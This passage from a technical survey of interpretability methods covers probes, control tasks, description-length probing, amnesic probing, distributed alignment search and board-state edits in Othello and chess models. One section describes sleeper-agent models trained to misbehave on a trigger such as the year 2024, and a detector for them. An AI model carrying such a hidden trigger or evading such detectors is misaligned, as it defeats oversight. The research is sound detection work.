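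| Source of the hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on a network that has learned nothing from context. They are more selective, however, which suggests that they depend less on recognising individual words.

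Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task's random tags make it unnatural and fairly trivial. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reads properties out of a language model by prompting it. This probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other experiments in the paper contradicted this. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. That assumption is doubtful because hidden states encode the word's identity, which alone determines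 its random tag.

A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must have used some information besides position, though the control can't show what.

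### A baseline with different rules

Random tags are a poor control when the variable follows from the input by a rule. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot across a grid. The training text contained each program and the grids before and after it ran, but not the grids in between. These intermediate grids are latent variables, and the researchers probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

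A strong probe could find these values by reading the program from the hidden state and executing it. To rule this out, Jin and Rinard trained a second set of probes on labels from altered rules, under which, for example, the command to turn right makes the robot turn left. Executing the program is equally hard under both sets of rules, so a probe that does all the work should score equally well on both. Their measure is

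$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M'),$$

where the first entry gives the rules behind the model's training text and the second gives the rules behind the probe's labels. A positive value means that training on text from $M$ made $M$'s latent variables easier to decode.

The value was positive for both linear and nonlinear probes. For states after 6 to 10 actions, which the training text had shown as final grids, the largest probe scored about 51%, about 15 points more than with the altered rules. For earlier and later states, it scored about 58%, but this was only 7 points more than with the altered rules. What the transformer had learned therefore contributed less to the higher score.

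The method requires a believable alternative to the real rules. Jin and Rinard admit that one is hard to find for parts of speech, since nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Amount of information and ease of reading it

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This leads to an awkward result. A model computes its hidden states $h$ from the input $x$, and no computation can add information about $z$ that the input lacks:

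$$I(h; z) \le I(x; z).$$

If different inputs always produce different hidden states, the hidden states hold exactly as much information about the slope as the raw examples do, whether or not the network has been trained. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure this information with the best probe available, however complex. That position is consistent, but measuring this information reveals little about what the model has computed.

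What training can change is how easily a probe finds the variable. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this ease in bits. They imagine that Alice knows the hidden states and the labels, Bob knows only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If both already have a probe that gives probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ to the correct label, the message takes

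$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also pay for it. In the online version, Alice sends the first few labels without compression. Both train the same probe on them, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

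$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} C_b, \qquad C_b = \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $C_b$ is the cost of block $b$ and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Eight yes-or-no labels can be encoded in blocks that end at labels 2, 4 and 8. The first two labels take one bit each. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from then on, the other six take 0.15 bits each and the total is 2.9 bits. If a second probe stays at 0.5 for labels 3 and 4 and reaches 0.9 only for the last four, the total is 4.6 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs more examples to get there.

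A variational version of the code directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Voita and Titov used it on the same ELMo task as Hewitt and Liang. On the word vectors below the first layer, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. On the first layer, the random tags needed 470 kilobits and the real ones 85. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, probes on the trained and untrained networks were 97.8% and 95.7% accurate, while their online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

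Description length replaces a hand-tuned limit on the probe with a penalty for its complexity. It still depends on the type of probe that Alice and Bob agree on, since a linear probe can't compress the exclusive-or at all. A short description may also reflect a correlated variable. Description length also doesn't show whether the model uses a variable. In the example with two copies of the slope, the ignored copy has the same description length as the one used to compute the output.

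Shen and colleagues address the correlations with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from a set of known features, such as word meaning, grammar and speaker. They then remove one group of features and measure how much less of the variation in the hidden states the probe explains. If removing grammar makes no difference while the word features remain, the probe gives no evidence that the hidden states contain grammatical information beyond the words. In their experiments, grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently. The method can control only for features that researchers include, and Shen and colleagues state that it is observational.

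### Removing what the probe found

To learn whether a model uses a variable, researchers have to intervene. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it reads from the hidden state and let the model continue. For a probe with the weight vector $w$, the new hidden state is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

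If performance drops, this counts as evidence that the model needed the information.

Removing the direction found by one probe is often not enough. In the example with two copies, a probe with weights (0, 1) turns (2, 2) into (2, 0), and the output doesn't change. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a procedure that trains a new probe after each removal until linear probes find nothing more. In the example, the next probe finds $a$, and removing it changes the output to 0. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probing score doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model depends on that property.

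The removal works only if the probe has found the right direction. Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma argued in 2022 that probes are unreliable for this purpose. They proved that a probe is likely to use features other than the concept, even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. In an extreme case, a hidden state holds a review's sentiment and topic, each as 1 or −1, and the two always agree in the probe's training data. A probe that separates the classes by the widest margin weights sentiment and topic equally, so $w = (1, 1)$. Removing this direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which erases the topic along with the sentiment.

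If the model's output depends only on the topic, it collapses because the procedure has removed the topic too, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had been using sentiment. The procedure also fails to remove sentiment from a positive review on the other topic, whose hidden state, (1, −1), is unchanged. Repeating the procedure can't help, because every training example is now (0, 0) and another probe would find nothing.

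An unchanged output is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may have redundant copies or other pathways. If a model stores a positive slope as two copies, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies the query by the larger one, erasing either copy alone doesn't change the output, even though the model uses the slope.

### Where decoding and causal effect come apart

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares the two in a vision transformer that counts objects. The transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and its final hidden state gives the answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model on artificial images with 1 to 10 black shapes until it counted without error.

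In one study, researchers trained linear probes to read the total object count from single tokens and ran interchange interventions on the same kinds of token. One experiment used an image with objects A and B and a copy of it without B. The researchers copied the hidden state of object A from the run on the first image into the run on the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though object A is present in both images.

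| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object, final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into CLS. This would explain why changing CLS in those layers has no effect, since later layers overwrite the change. By the final layers, CLS already contains the necessary information, and the counts in the object tokens are unused, like the extra copy of the slope.

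The evidence that a state can hold information without affecting the answer is stronger than the evidence that it can affect the answer without holding that information. Each probe had only about 750 of the 1,000 images to learn from, and had to fit ten classes from 768 numbers. More data or a nonlinear probe might have read the middle object tokens better. But the interventions suggest that these tokens hold only part of the count. In an image with three objects, copying in the state of one object raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. The researchers saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

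*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The researchers prompted the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements. The probe, a single direction at layer 20, still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

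They then subtracted groups of features from the hidden state. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13.0% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6.1%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1.0%. The probe's reading shifted by 24% when the probe-only features were removed, but by only 5% when the shared ones were. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap in flipped answers narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

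The probe's direction still mattered, since removing all of it flipped 18.1% of the answers. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading, taking their activity into account, flipped 17.6%. The probe's weights were misleading because they can point to features that are rarely active. The removals didn't make the model honest, since nearly all flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, which reconstructed the hidden states imperfectly.

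In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed both properties through training, using eight public training snapshots from each of six Pythia language models, which ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by training step 1,000. The models' own outputs improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over the whole of training.

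Xun also added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot, the effect was within two standard deviations of that of the random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that pushing toward the answer made it less likely, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. Only one was positive, and chance alone would produce about two results of that size in 48 tests.

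The title describes representations that become readable before they become causal, but the data mainly show that they become readable, since no model reached a lasting causal effect. The probes' near-perfect scores at step 1,000 may have come from reading something already plain in the input, as probes could in Hewitt and Liang's untrained network. The interventions were also weak. No effect exceeded 0.016 on the output-score scale, and measurement noise in the two largest models was about 0.03, so a small real effect there could have gone unnoticed. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, gave results in the same direction, but they counted as weak under the study's preset criteria.

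### Probes as detectors

These objections matter little if the aim is only to predict. A detector may rely on a correlated feature, or on information that the model ignores, as long as the link to what it predicts holds wherever people use the detector. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for checking whether hidden states contain sensitive information, comparing layers, sorting cases before closer study and suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention. If a speech model's hidden states reveal who is speaking, that is a privacy problem whether or not the model uses the speaker's identity.

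Their main example concerns sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector in 2024 without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They took pairs of prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average hidden state for one answer from the average for the other:

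$$u_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{yes}}[h_\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no}}[h_\ell].$$

The dot product of $u_\ell$ with a new hidden state then separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers attribute this to a large difference between the two groups of hidden states, which appears along many directions. The detector therefore doesn't show how the model produces harmful behaviour, and it might fail on a model whose harmful behaviour changes the hidden states less.

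A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one prompt in a thousand is triggered, a million prompts produce 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. Such a detector can be used to select cases for human review or slower tests, but its output alone shouldn't be used to decide them.

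## Editing a variable and checking the counterfactual

An edit of a latent variable succeeds only if the output matches the counterfactual prediction. If a model has inferred a slope of 2 and outputs 6 for a query of 3, copying in a slope of 5 must change the output to 15.

A successful edit also leaves the other variables alone. Let the line have an intercept $c$, so that $g(x_*, z, c) = z x_* + c$. With a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1, the answer at 3 is 7. The researchers now copy the slope from a second context, which has a slope of 5, an intercept of 4 and an answer of 19. The output has to be

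$$g(3, 5, 1) = 5 \cdot 3 + 1 = 16.$$

If the answer after the edit is 19, the edit has copied the second context's intercept as well as its slope. The two contexts need different intercepts for this check to work. If the second context's intercept were also 1, its own answer would be 16, which is also the correct answer after editing only the slope. An edit that copied the intercept, or even the finished answer, would then look like an edit of the slope.

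### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not sit in a single entry of a hidden state. Suppose a model stores the slope and intercept as $h = (z + c,\; z - c)$. The first context then gives (3, 1) and the second gives (9, 1). Copying the first entry produces an answer of 19, and copying the second changes nothing, because both contexts have a 1 there. The slope lies along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the researchers replace only the part of the hidden state that lies along $u$, they get

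$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + u\,u^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = (3, 1) + (3, 3) = (6, 4).$$

The new slope is 5 (half the sum of the two entries) and the old intercept is 1 (half their difference), so the answer is 16.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by gradient descent. The researchers first choose a variable, a layer and a position. The search then goes as follows:

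1. In the base run, the model processes one context and a query.
2. In the source run, it processes a context in which the variable has another value, and the researchers record the hidden state $h_s$ at the chosen location.
3. A matrix $\Pi$ defines the subspace to swap. Its columns are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which start out arbitrary.
4. The researchers repeat the base run but replace its hidden state $h_b$ with $h_b + \Pi\Pi^\top(h_s - h_b)$. The later layers then run as usual.
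5. A loss compares the output with the correct counterfactual answer. Its gradient changes $\Pi$, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
6. After training on many pairs of contexts, the researchers test the final $\Pi$ on pairs that they held out.

One pair would not be enough. In the example above, the direction (3, −1) also gives 16 at a query of 3, because it changes the slope to 3.8 and the intercept to 4.6. The same edit gives 42.6 at a query of 10, where the correct answer is 51.

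The search needs a value for $k$ in advance, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that people have to find a suitable one by hand. Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ as well. It rotates the hidden state and learns a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of each rotated entry comes from the source run.

### Causal abstraction

DAS tests whether a simpler algorithm, such as "infer the slope, then multiply it by the query", is a causal abstraction of a network. The algorithm qualifies if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For example, setting the slope to 5 in the algorithm gives 15 at a query of 3. Swapping the matching part of the network's hidden state and running the remaining layers must also give 15, and the two results must agree for other slopes and queries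 too.

An alignment map matches each variable to a part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an invertible function $\phi$ that turns each hidden state into a new list of numbers of the same length. Each variable gets its own block of the list, and one block stays unused. To edit a variable, researchers apply $\phi$, replace that variable's block and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary hidden state. In DAS, $\phi$ is linear. In practice, researchers swap in only values that the network computes on some input, so a good result for slopes between −3 and 3 leaves a slope of 1,000 untested.

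*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. DAS therefore can't reveal a variable that nobody has proposed. A good match also doesn't rule out other algorithms. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that many algorithms can align with the same network.

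A subspace can align perfectly with one variable but represent a different one. Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments both for whether two items are equal and for whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". But they could split the entailment subspace into parts that represented the identities of the words. Copying those identities from another run also copies the relation between the words, so the edit succeeds even if the network has not yet computed that relation at this point. The equality subspace did not split in this way, so it is better evidence for an abstract variable.

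### Scoring an edit

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out swaps after which the model gives the correct counterfactual answer. Some swaps don't change the correct answer. For example, when the query is 0, the answer equals the intercept whatever the slope is. A model can therefore score well on IIA even if the edit does nothing.

Mittal and colleagues correct for this with a baseline $B$, the accuracy on the same counterfactual answers without any edit. They report

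$$\frac{\text{IIA} - B}{1 - B}.$$

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90 with a baseline of 0.60 gives a normalized score of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Out of 100 tests, the unedited model already gets 60 right. If those 60 stay right, the edit has corrected 30 of the other 40. An edit that corrects all 40 but spoils 10 of the 60 gets the same score, even though it damages answers that should have stayed the same. Researchers can distinguish the two edits by reporting results for the two groups of tests separately.

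### The Alchemy test

Mittal and colleagues ran this test on both their explicit and their implicit model. They used Alchemy, a puzzle in which potions turn stones into other stones. Each context consists of transformations that follow the same hidden chemistry, and the model has to predict what a given potion does to a given stone. A chemistry has three latents:

| Latent | What it determines | Possible values |
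|---|---|---|
| Graph | Which transformations between hidden stone types are possible | 109 |
| Potion map | Which hidden potion each visible potion stands for | 48 |
| Stone map | Which hidden stone type each visible stone stands for | 32 |

Together they allow 167,424 chemistries. The researchers kept 100,000 for evaluation and trained on the rest.

The researchers applied DAS to one latent at a time. They used base and source contexts that differed only in that latent and ran the model on every possible query. They learned a single ten-dimensional subspace that had to work for all training pairs and queries, then measured IIA on held-out pairs. In the explicit model, they searched only the bottleneck, and edits there produced correct counterfactual predictions. In the implicit model, they found no subspace where edits did so.

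The architecture explains part of the success. If researchers copy the whole bottleneck vector from the source run, an explicit model must give the same answer it would give for the source context. That context differs from the base only in the edited latent, so its correct answer is also the correct counterfactual answer. A full copy would therefore pass whenever the model answers correctly for the source context. The experiment also shows that copying ten dimensions is enough, out of a vector that probably had 256.

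The experiment does not show that each latent has its own subspace. The base and source contexts shared the other two latents, so copying those as well would have made no difference. The same ten dimensions could have encoded the entire chemistry and passed the test for all three latents. A stricter test would use source contexts that differ from the base contexts in all three latents. After an edit to the graph, the model would then have to combine the new graph with the old potion and stone maps.

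### What a failed search can show

In the 2024 version of the study, Mittal and colleagues do not specify which layers and positions of the implicit model they searched. They describe the procedure in general terms, with the bottleneck as an example location. This omission matters because an eight-layer transformer with a long context has about a thousand hidden states, and the result can depend on which one is chosen.

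The hidden state of the query token after the last layer determines the model's answer. If the source run uses the same query as the base run, as the description suggests, copying this whole state copies the source run's answer, which in this experiment is also the correct counterfactual. The implicit model would then pass the test even though nobody had located the graph or either map. Before the first layer, each context token holds one example, and replacing one example out of 16 or more can hardly replace a whole chemistry.

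Researchers can guard against copied answers by giving the source run a different query. If the source context has a slope of 5 and its query is 4, the source run's answer is 20, but the edited base run, with a query of 3, should give 15. A bottleneck doesn't need this precaution, because the context network never receives the query and so can't store an answer to it.

Even at a sensible layer, a search may fail because the latent is spread over several positions. Suppose four positions each hold a copy of the slope, and a later layer averages them. Changing one copy from 2 to 5 raises the average to 2.75 and the answer for input 3 to 8.25. Changing all four copies to 5 gives 15, but a search that edits one position at a time does not include that edit.

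The subspace may also be too small. If the implicit model gives each of the 109 graphs its own direction, a ten-dimensional swap leaves most of the old graph in place. A linear subspace also cannot isolate some nonlinear codes, and gradient descent can get stuck on a poor choice of directions. Finally, the model may work like Machine B and never compute the latent.

The failure is consistent with all of these explanations. It shows that the bottleneck was easier to edit with this method, which is a practical advantage, but the implicit model may still have an editable latent. Researchers have successfully edited latents in other models that have no bottleneck.

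### When the alignment map does the work

A more flexible alignment map could find latents that a linear one misses, but it could also appear to find latents that the model does not have. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that at every layer each possible output has some hidden state that produces it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is.

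As an extreme example, suppose the layers after the edit only output the first number of the hidden state. Every input has a different hidden state, so a flexible map can recover the base context and the query from it. When researchers swap in a slope of 5, the map can multiply it by the query, 3, and return a hidden state whose first number is 15. The model then gives the correct output even though the map did the multiplication.

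Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training finds such maps. They trained a small network to take four vectors and output "yes" if the first pair and the last pair both match or neither does. With linear maps, the variables for whether each pair matches were much harder to edit in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a nonlinear map (a reversible ten-layer network), IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Someone who used only linear maps might have concluded that these variables are located in the early layers. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%.

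They also used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a nonlinear map could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start of training.

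Linear maps gave more plausible results, with IIA rising roughly in line with the model's accuracy and coming close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear encoding but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The results also depended on which data were held out. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names. An equally strict test for Alchemy would exclude some graphs from the search completely, instead of holding out only pairs.

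The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. In the equality task, one proposed algorithm first copies the whole first vector into a variable. Its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer, even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

The strongest form of the objection doesn't apply to the Alchemy test, because the test used a linear projection onto ten dimensions, which can't recognise individual contexts and look up answers for them. But Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods scored above chance on random models. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the explicit model would show how much of the score the search alone can produce.

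### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

A linear edit can also give perfect counterfactuals for the wrong reason. Suppose a model passes the slope to its output through a number $s$. At another location it has two more numbers, $d$ and $e$. The first always equals the slope, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, though later layers would respond if it changed:

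$$\hat y = (s + 2e)\, x_*.$$

The pair $(d, e)$ is (2, 0) for a slope of 2 and (5, 0) for a slope of 5. Copying $d$ alone has no effect because no later layer uses it. Copying $e$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But if DAS swaps the part along the diagonal (1, 1), the pair becomes (3.5, 1.5), and the output at a query of 3 is $(2 + 3) \cdot 3 = 15$, the correct answer for a slope of 5. The same direction gives the correct answer for any two slopes and any query, so no set of held-out pairs would expose the error. In normal runs, neither $d$ nor $e$ contributes to the answer.

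Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described this as an interpretability illusion. The swap uses the difference in an unused number to activate a dormant pathway. They reported cases in language models, in the name task above and in the recall of facts. To detect the illusion, they split the learned direction into a part that later layers use and a part that those layers don't, then repeated the swap with only the first part. If the effect depended on the unused part, they treated it with suspicion.

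Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this criterion also rejects good explanations, and that the cases in language models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The code $(z + c,\; z - c)$ illustrates the first point. At a query of 1 the answer is $z + c$, so a model that only receives this query needs only the first entry. The correct edit of the slope still changes both entries, from (3, 1) to (6, 4), and gives the right answer, 6. Swapping only the first entry gives 9. The correct direction therefore depends on an entry the model ignores, even though the edit is not spurious.

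An ignored part is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't conclusive. Researchers can hold the suspicious numbers fixed in normal runs and check whether the answers change. Fixing $d$ and $e$ at their averages leaves every answer correct, because the slope passes through $s$. In the model with two entries, fixing the first at its average ruins the answers. As with amnesic probing, though, a spare copy of the slope can hide the effect of fixing a number.

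### Unnatural states and later corrections

In the illusion example, the edited state had $e = 1.5$, a value that no input produces. Edits often combine parts of two runs into a state the model never reaches on its own, and its response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes alignment maps that reserve one block of numbers for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Unusual values are a problem only when they affect the output, so they are harmless in that block.

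An edit can fail even when it changes a number the model uses. Suppose a model stores the slope twice, and a later layer outputs 0 whenever the copies disagree. Changing only one copy leaves a mismatched pair, such as (5, 2), so the model outputs 0. Researchers might wrongly conclude that they had edited something other than the slope, although the model uses that copy on all normal inputs.

Later layers may also undo an edit, because in an ordinary transformer they can still draw on the examples. Suppose one of them recomputes the slope as 2 and moves the stored value halfway toward it. An edited slope of 5 then falls to 3.5, and the answer at 3 is 10.5. With a full correction, the answer would return to 6 and the edit would seem to have had no effect. Something similar probably happened in the vision transformer that Huang and Chang studied, where the CLS token held the count in the middle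 layers but copying it there changed nothing.

Other parts of the model can also compensate for an edit. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied the name task in GPT-2 small and found backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the heads normally responsible. An edit that fails in an ordinary model may therefore have changed the right variable too early, or changed only one of several copies.

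### Which problems a bottleneck removes

In an explicit model, the prediction network has no access to the examples, so after an edit it can recover the old slope only from what remains in the bottleneck. If the bottleneck vector holds two copies of the slope and the network averages them, changing one copy from 2 to 5 gives a slope of 3.5 instead of 5. Researchers can rule this out by replacing the whole vector. This is harder in an implicit model, where they would have to replace the hidden states of the whole context.

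Replacing the whole vector also avoids unnatural states. The context network produced the new vector from a real context, so the prediction network responds to it exactly as it would in a normal run. The swap requires no alignment map and activates only pathways that the source context also activates. However, it changes everything the model took from the context at once, so it isolates one latent only if all the others have the same values in both contexts.

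Most of the problems return when researchers swap only part of the vector. A bottleneck of 256 numbers may have many directions that hardly vary across normal contexts, and training barely constrains how the prediction network responds to changes along them. If a learned subspace includes such a direction, swapping it can activate a dormant pathway. The swap can also change other latents, and a sufficiently flexible map can still do part of the computation itself.

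The bottleneck makes these problems easier to check. In the Alchemy test, the source context has exactly the latents that the edited vector is meant to express, so researchers could compare the edited vector with the source vector. As a baseline, they could measure the distance between vectors from different examples of the same chemistry. If the edited vector is much farther from the source vector than that, the correct answers may depend on a state that no real context produces.

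## Editing variables in models without a bottleneck

People can edit variables in several ordinary networks that were not designed with a specific place to store them, a possibility that the failed search in the Alchemy test left open. The strongest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, because the game's rules determine the correct prediction after every edit.

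### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Four squares start full, which leaves 60 for moves.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello games in 2022. Each token represented the square played in one move, and the model learned to predict the next token without being given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised openings can't explain this, because when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible first moves from the training data, the error rate on those games was still 0.02%.

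The board state is a latent variable, since it determines which moves are legal but doesn't appear in the list of moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To edit the board, the researchers changed the hidden state $h$ step by step until the probe $q$ gave the board they wanted, $B'$:

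$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}(q(h), B').$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. They edited the activation at the latest move's position in a middle layer and again in every later layer, because the later layers could otherwise have restored the old board from the earlier moves.

The test used 1,000 edits that each changed one square. If the edited board allowed $N$ legal moves, the errors were the illegal moves among the model's $N$ most likely moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially strong because no training game contained such a board, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

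### "Mine" and "yours"

These edits relied on a nonlinear probe, and Sutter and colleagues have shown that a flexible map can itself do part of the computation attributed to the model. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe is enough if it instead predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the later layers, these probes classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

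The original labels, black and white, obscured this simple code. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and 0 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. This is exclusive-or with its outputs reversed, so a linear probe on $m$ and $t$ gets at most three of the four cases right. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong description of the variable.

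Nanda and colleagues then edited squares by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state. This worked about as well as the nonlinear method, with roughly 0.1 errors per case. One fixed direction for a square can't encode which moves become legal, because that depends on the surrounding discs, so the later layers must have computed the legal moves.

Li and colleagues described the model's internal board as a world representation, but critics have questioned how much that implies. Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model with a coherent picture of the game should allow the same continuations after any two move sequences that lead to the same position, and should distinguish sequences that lead to different ones. The model trained on random games did well on their tests, but a version trained on championship games did poorly, although most of its predicted moves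 were legal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) suggests that the model computes the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular pattern of neighbouring squares, instead of one general procedure. Both criticisms concern how the model computes the board and how consistently it does so, but the edits still show that later layers use the result.

### Chess

Adam Karvonen found a similar representation in chess models in 2024. He trained transformers on transcripts of online games, and linear probes recovered the pieces on nearly all squares. He also found a direction for player skill. Skill is closer to a task latent than the board state is, because it stays roughly constant during a game and shapes every move. When games began with 20 random moves, a model won about 17% of them against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the skill direction raised this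 to about 43%. The model had evidently learned to continue messy games with weak play, and the edit partly reversed this.

Davis and colleagues compared two ways of finding the directions to edit in a chess transformer. They judged each edit by the probability the model gave to legal moves afterward. Edits using linear probes trained directly on the hidden states succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 41% for edits using a sparse autoencoder. Probes have an advantage here because people already know which variable they want and can label it. The hidden states also depended mainly on the current board position, regardless of the time step, so the same edit could work at different points in a game.

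### Task vectors

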